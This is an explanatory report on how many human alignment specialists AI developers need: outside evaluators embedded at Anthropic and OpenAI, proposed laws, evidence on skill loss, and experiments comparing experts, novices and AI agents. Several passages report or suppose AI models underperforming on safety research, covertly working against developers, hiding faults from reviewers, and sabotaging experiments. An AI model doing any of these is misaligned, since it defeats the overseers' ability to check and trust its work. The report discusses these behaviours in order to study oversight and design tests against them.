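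Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

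Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons. This work needs a different kind of expert, since an alignment researcher may know nothing about pathogens.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has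 six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that it would give assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Critics replied that this wasn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that this kind of assessment has no standards yet,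 that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to expand the arrangement.

The dispute matters for counting specialists because experts can do little without access. Someone who spends six weeks working out from documents what an employee could have explained in an afternoon adds very little capacity. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can also approve members of the research teams in many cases. If a company turns down the most critical candidates, there are fewer qualified outsiders, and it is less likely that one of them will question a shared assumption.

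A dozen people at two companies is a small number, but it could grow quickly. If ten developers each had twelve embedded evaluators, they would need 120, equal to a fifth of the researchers counted in 2025. Most would have to be fairly senior and would come from the same small group that developers want for their own research. Until more people are trained, each specialist who starts auditing a company will probably stop doing research somewhere else.

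Laws could make the demand permanent. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and independent tests, and would let the government block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. The wait would let the same number of human specialists do more work on each model. Twelve evaluators working 40 hours a week would have about 4,100 to 6,200 hours to examine each one.

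A requirement to hire auditors doesn't by itself make them competent. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and that the public be able to report misconduct. A register would show how many auditors there are, but not how many could find a hidden aim in an AI system, because enrolling isn't a test of skill.

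The European Union's AI Act comes closer to defining competence. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and can't do, interpret their output, resist relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules could eventually require very many people, but most would oversee a particular product rather than do alignment research. The Act also includes no method for testing overseers' competence. This gap is serious because the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

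### Will the skills last?

A shortage of senior people is more serious if today's beginners won't replace them, and Catalini and colleagues doubt that they will. People traditionally become experts by doing years of routine work, which companies now give to AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. Alignment specialists do something similar on purpose when they write benchmarks and auditing tools, so that their knowledge can be applied more widely than they could apply it themselves. The next generation may then learn to use these tools without learning why they work.

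Anthropic published a randomised trial in January 2026 that tested part of this. In the trial, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, worked on two programming tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas behind the library. Those with AI averaged 50%, and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

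The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to catch an AI's mistakes. Engineers who had the assistant write the code and paid little attention to the result mostly scored under 40%, while those who asked it to explain things, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored 65% or more. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may have been more curious to begin with. Still, the results suggest that a beginner can use AI and still learn.

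This trial is fairly relevant to alignment, since junior researchers spend much of their time writing code with unfamiliar tools. But it lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so it shows that people who used AI learned less from one task, not whether they would catch up after a year. Agents may also let them work on many more projects in that year. Someone who learns three-quarters as much from each project (50 ÷ 67) but completes twice as many could still learn more overall.

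Experienced people may lose skills too. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, and the study compared these with colonoscopies done before AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the change and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

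The study wasn't randomised, so AI may not have caused the fall of six percentage points, though it would be alarming if it had. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been more tired. Three months also seems a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have paid less attention when the software wasn't there to prompt them, in which case a reminder might reverse most of the fall. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, so patients may still benefit overall.

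Looking for an adenoma on a screen is a little like looking for a worrying passage in a long transcript, because most of what a person sees is harmless and it is easy to let the software decide where to look. An alignment reviewer will nearly always have AI help, but she still needs her own judgement, most of all when she has reason to distrust the AI that is helping her, as the investigators at OpenAI did. Unlike a doctor's software, that AI might try to hide what she is looking for.

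The most direct evidence about AI developers comes from Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in August 2025. Most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. Some worried that their skills were fading, and Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude well takes the skills that people may lose by relying on it. A few deliberately practised without Claude. Others said that colleagues now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a person, so junior staff had less contact with the people who might have taught them.

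These are opinions rather than measurements of skill, and the staff of one company with a strong interest in AI aren't a typical group. They also disagreed, and some thought they were learning faster because Claude helped them do work outside their speciality. A later Anthropic study of 2,000 Claude users, summarised in Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, found that people felt slightly less capable over six months. This isn't conclusive either, because someone who takes on harder work may feel less capable while becoming more so.

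Teaching provides better evidence that AI can build skills. In a Harvard trial published in 2025, 194 physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an ordinary class that used active learning, in random order. They learned considerably more from the tutor, and typically in less time. Its designers had told it to guide students through a problem without giving away the solution, while the engineers in Anthropic's trial had an ordinary assistant that would write the code if they asked. The contrast suggests that AI's effect on skills depends on whether people still have to do the thinking. Both trials tested material with known answers, though, and research judgement may be harder to teach this way.

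Alignment teams could design their work with this in mind. A junior researcher might audit a model with a planted fault and write down her conclusion before she sees the AI's report. She would get quick feedback, and her team would find out whether she can catch things that the AI misses. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect practice in AI simulations to help people master a subject faster. Audits done this way would reduce the team's output, since an agent could do them alone in less time, and a company racing its competitors might not accept that.

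Time may also be short. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, when somebody who joins the field in 2027 would have only three or four years of experience. If he is right, most senior reviewers at that point will be people who already work in alignment or who move into it from neighbouring fields such as computer security. If automation takes ten years longer, most of them could be today's beginners, provided that employers still give beginners enough work to learn from.

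## What experiments would show how much expertise is needed?

The published experiments would give little help to a developer deciding whether to hire ten more alignment specialists or assign the same work to its other engineers. Most compared people with agents, and hardly any compared people who know a lot about alignment with people who know little while giving both groups the same agents, tools and time. Researchers could run such comparisons now.

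### Who directs the agents?

The most direct test would compare teams of agents directed by specialists, teams directed by programmers who have never worked on alignment, and teams given only the research question, with nobody directing them. All the teams would have the same model, the same computing budget and one week to work. The directors could choose an approach, read the results and tell the agents to start again.

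Each team would work on two problems. One would be a fault that a benchmark measures, and the organisers would score the fix with an audit that no team had seen. The other would be an open-ended question, and reviewers would judge the papers without knowing who had directed the work. If Wentworth is right, the specialists' teams should do clearly better, at least on the open-ended question. If all three sets of teams do equally well on both problems, agents don't need experts to direct this kind of research. If novices match the specialists and both beat the undirected teams, the agents need supervision, but the supervisor doesn't need to know much about alignment.

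Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which non-experts and agents work on research problems that people have solved too recently for the agents to have learned the solutions in training. The organisers would vary how the teams divide and review the work, and count how often they reach the correct result. Adding a group of experts would make this a test of expertise. But the experts might have read the solutions, so it would be better to use unpublished results, as in the shadow evaluations.

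The organisers could also vary how much time the specialists give. Some teams might get an hour of advice on the first day and others a day every week. If the single hour helps nearly as much as the weekly day, a few specialists could direct many agents.

Agents may try less hard at safety research than at other work, which would complicate these experiments. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks presented as safety research than otherwise matched tasks that were not. An undirected team might therefore do badly because its agents held back, and a novice might be less likely than an expert to notice. Giving the agents some matched tasks with no mention of safety would help to separate lack of effort from lack of ability.

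### As many attempts as the agents

In Anthropic's study of ten faults, each human idea got one attempt, while the agents' winning entry was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer contest would give researchers 150 attempts each, the same leaderboard, and agents to write their code. At an hour per attempt, each researcher would need about four weeks. Twenty researchers would cost $450,000 at the study's rate of $150 an hour, slightly more than the outside investigators at OpenAI spent on model use.

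The organisers would plot each side's best score against the number of attempts, using an audit that was not used to choose the methods. If the researchers caught up with equal attempts, the agents' lead would have come from having more attempts. Agents would still be cheaper, but the result would not show that they had better ideas. If the agents stayed ahead, they would be better at this task. If the researchers pulled ahead, expert judgement would be worth paying for even on problems with a clear score.

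A smaller version of this experiment would need no new human work. Anthropic could compare the average human idea with the agents' average first method, since neither the humans nor the agents had seen any scores when they proposed these.

### Searching for planted errors

Researchers could plant known errors in AI-written alignment papers and give the papers to reviewers with different amounts of experience, all with the same AI assistant. They would count the errors each group found and the false alarms it raised. If specialists found many more errors than other competent programmers, developers would need specialists as reviewers. If both groups found about the same number, developers could recruit from a much larger pool. If neither group found many, that would support Bowkis and colleagues' worry that expert review misses important errors.

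The errors have to be hard enough to find. When Litvak ran this kind of test with psychology papers, the AI systems found his first set of errors too easily, so he made harder ones by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. The test should also penalise false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise do well. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the 100 errors.

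Reviewers would also need the code and data behind each paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer given only the text can't tell whether the reported experiments were fabricated, and the same is largely true of a human reviewer.

Suppose that novices find 50% of the errors and specialists find 70%. The number of judgements needed in each group, where one judgement is one reviewer looking for one error, is roughly

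n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study the usual 80% chance of detecting a real one. For detection rates of 50% and 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 90 judgements per group. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more judgements.

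| Detection rates to tell apart | Independent judgements per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |

Nine specialists who each looked for ten errors would make 90 judgements, but these wouldn't be independent, because a good reviewer will tend to find most of her ten. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of judgements needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per reviewer and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. If ρ is 0.1, each group needs about 171 judgements, or 18 reviewers. If it is 0.3, each group needs 34 reviewers. The study also needs many different errors, because if everyone looks for the same ten, it will mainly show who is better at finding those ten.

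### Why a handful of experts can't settle it

Most of the evidence about experts in alignment comes from very few people. Four teams played Anthropic's auditing game, one person looked for the saboteurs, and three people investigated the Hugging Face attack. These cases show that some experts can do the work, but not that other people couldn't.

Adding an equally small group of novices wouldn't help much. Suppose five specialists and five novices each looked for one error, and the true detection rates were 70% and 50%. A standard significance test would detect the difference only about one time in 25, so a developer would learn almost nothing from a nonsignificant result. A significant result would exaggerate the difference, because with groups this small the observed gap must be at least 80 percentage points to reach significance, four times the true gap.

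The closest existing study can't establish how much expertise auditors need. Shenoy and colleagues had 25 people with varying experience carry out 104 audits of AI safety experiments, some of which a researcher had deliberately corrupted. Auditors had 90 minutes and AI help for each audit. They gave a corrupted experiment a higher probability of sabotage than an honest one 59% of the time (uncertainty range 37% to 77%), compared with 50% for guessing. Experience had no clear relationship with success, but only 15 auditors reported theirs, some experience categories contained only one or two people, and auditors examined different experiments. Shenoy and colleagues think that people with more experience of safety research might do significantly better.

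They also found that dividing reviewing time among several people may help. Three people's combined findings from their first 30 minutes scored 39% on identifying the major flaws, compared with 25% for one person's findings from the full 90 minutes. Reaching 39% in practice would require someone to pick out the correct diagnoses from three conflicting reports, which may itself take expertise.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version, in which an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and people search for them with help from other agents. This would test whether reviewers notice when papers fit together badly, as well as when a single paper contains a mistake. The organisers would record which kinds of error reviewers missed with each method.

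### Who should write the benchmarks?

People wrote or chose the benchmarks in Anthropic's experiments, so the results don't show whether agents could have done that equally well. An experiment could test this by having experts and agents each write a benchmark for the same fault, with the same deadline. Other agents would then train many small models against one benchmark or the other. Over the next six months, auditors who had seen neither benchmark would look for new examples of the fault.

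The better benchmark would be the one whose scores best predicted which models would fail. If the experts' benchmarks predicted this better, developers would have a good reason to keep experts making them. If the agents' benchmarks predicted it equally well, agents could take over some of the work that Cotton-Barratt expects to be hardest to automate. The auditors would have to search every model equally hard, because a fault that nobody looks for won't count against the benchmark that missed it.

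Developers might avoid the six-month wait by using past failures. They could give experts and agents only what a company knew before a bad release, ask them to write launch tests, and see whether the tests would have caught the fault. The GPT-4o update would be a poor choice because what went wrong is now widely known, and accounts of it are probably in newer models' training data. Unpublished failures from companies' own records would work better.

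*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how hard it is to judge a safety benchmark by an outside measure. It cites a study of 12 models in which four benchmarks of agent safety agreed poorly with one another. In its own comparisons, the strongest adjusted correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, between a benchmark of harmful tasks and safety under jailbreak attempts. But the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. Telling a good benchmark from a slightly better one would take far more than 19 models, so small, cheap models would be more practical.

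### Taking human review away

The software company that doubled its output cut human review, but it didn't choose at random which changes would skip review, so we can't tell from its experience what reviewers would have caught. A developer could run a randomized trial on audit reports about small research models that it will never release. Agents would write the reports and decide whether each model passed. A specialist would review a random third of the decisions before they took effect, a junior engineer would review another third, and nobody would review the rest. A panel that didn't know who, if anyone, had reviewed each decision would later recheck them all.

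If the unreviewed decisions were wrong no more often than the reviewed ones, the developer could stop reviewing this kind of report. If the specialists prevented more mistakes than the junior engineers, expertise would explain part of the benefit of review. If both groups prevented the same number, any careful review might be enough.

Serious mistakes may be rare, so the trial would have to be large. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 reports per group by the same formula, or 6,900 in all. Rechecking them at ten minutes each would take 1,150 hours, or about 29 forty-hour weeks for one person. The developer could run a smaller trial by planting faults in some of the models, but it would learn less about how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use.

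### Benchmarks that exist or are on the way

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 22 November 2026) proposed a large benchmark covering many kinds of AI safety research. Nobody has built it yet, and its name is only a suggestion. Its tasks, such as auditing games and making models resist jailbreaks, would have numerical scores that are easy to check. Researchers could use it to decide which tasks to give to which model, and companies might compete for the highest score. It might also reveal when a new model was deliberately doing badly at safety research.

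frmsaul expects people to keep deciding which numbers are worth improving, working out what threats to prepare for and interpreting surprising results. The benchmark would therefore measure how much work agents could take over, but not how much expertise the remaining work needs. Scores from specialists and novices on the same tasks would make it more useful for that purpose.

According to frmsaul, two small data companies already specialise in safety research tasks. Some narrower benchmarks also exist, including AuditBench, which contains 56 models with hidden behaviours. Another, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can investigate a model's internals. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, the agent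 has to pick the feature that best matches it from 131,072 options.

The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features that experts had selected. The top agent score was close to the expert score for finding a feature that responded to the right texts (92.9 against 98.9), but much lower for finding one that would make the model write about the concept (31.5 against 57.8). The expert score comes from a curated set of answers, though, and Tan and colleagues didn't have experts and novices attempt the tasks under the agents' conditions, so the gap doesn't show how much skill a person would need.

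Conceptual research is harder to turn into a benchmark because nobody has the answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by rating arguments instead of conclusions. It contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Raters judged how central each critique was to the position, how strong, correct and clear it was, and how much of it was irrelevant. A model then rates the same critiques. It loses points when it ranks two critiques of the same position in the opposite order from the human rater, and more points if the human thought one was much better.

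In one example, somebody claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the statement about what she believes is already a moral claim. The experts rated this critique close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, because reporting somebody's moral belief isn't making a moral claim. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

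GPT-5 had the lowest error of the models tested, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. However, one person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Most of the team's long critiques were strong, so a model might also do well by recognising their style. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that style is a problem. Having a few dozen philosophers, alignment researchers and novices rate the same critiques would be fairly cheap and would show whether experts agree with one another more than with novices.

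*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement about research proposals. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion raised the estimated agreement between them from 53% to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five helped raise it to 77%, but left just 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. The margin of error was about ten points, so the model may have done little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

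Baig and colleagues treat the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so TASTE can't show whether the researchers are right. A model with better judgement would lose marks every time it disagreed with them. To test the researchers too, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced the more useful result. AI agents now make that affordable for small experiments, although people would still have to agree on what counted as useful.

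Bowkis and colleagues propose two more ways to measure agents' judgement. One is to give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project up to some point, and compare how well the agent and human researchers continue the work. The other is to have agents forecast groups of events that depend on one another. These forecasting questions have definite answers, and they would test whether agents can combine related evidence, as a safety assessment requires.

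### The result nobody can safely observe

The ideal experiment would compare developers who use many specialists with developers who use none. Both groups would build systems far more capable than people, and the result would be which systems turned out to be aligned. Nobody can run this experiment responsibly, so every practical test has to measure something else, such as the number of planted errors that reviewers find.

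These tests could make expertise look less important than it is. Somebody has to think of an error before planting it, and specialists may be most valuable for finding errors that nobody has thought of yet. A trial on harmless models also leaves out any model that behaves well until it could do real damage. But the tests could instead exaggerate the value of expertise, because specialists would probably design them and might plant the errors that people with their training look for.

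Sandwiching experiments, which Bowkis and colleagues also recommend, would give a partial answer by having novices attempt tasks that only experts can judge. Organisers could repeat the tests with each new generation of agents. If specialists' advantage over novices shrank each time, developers could plan to rely on fewer specialists, though they would still be guessing about systems beyond any they had tested. If the advantage grew, developers would need to start training more specialists well in advance.
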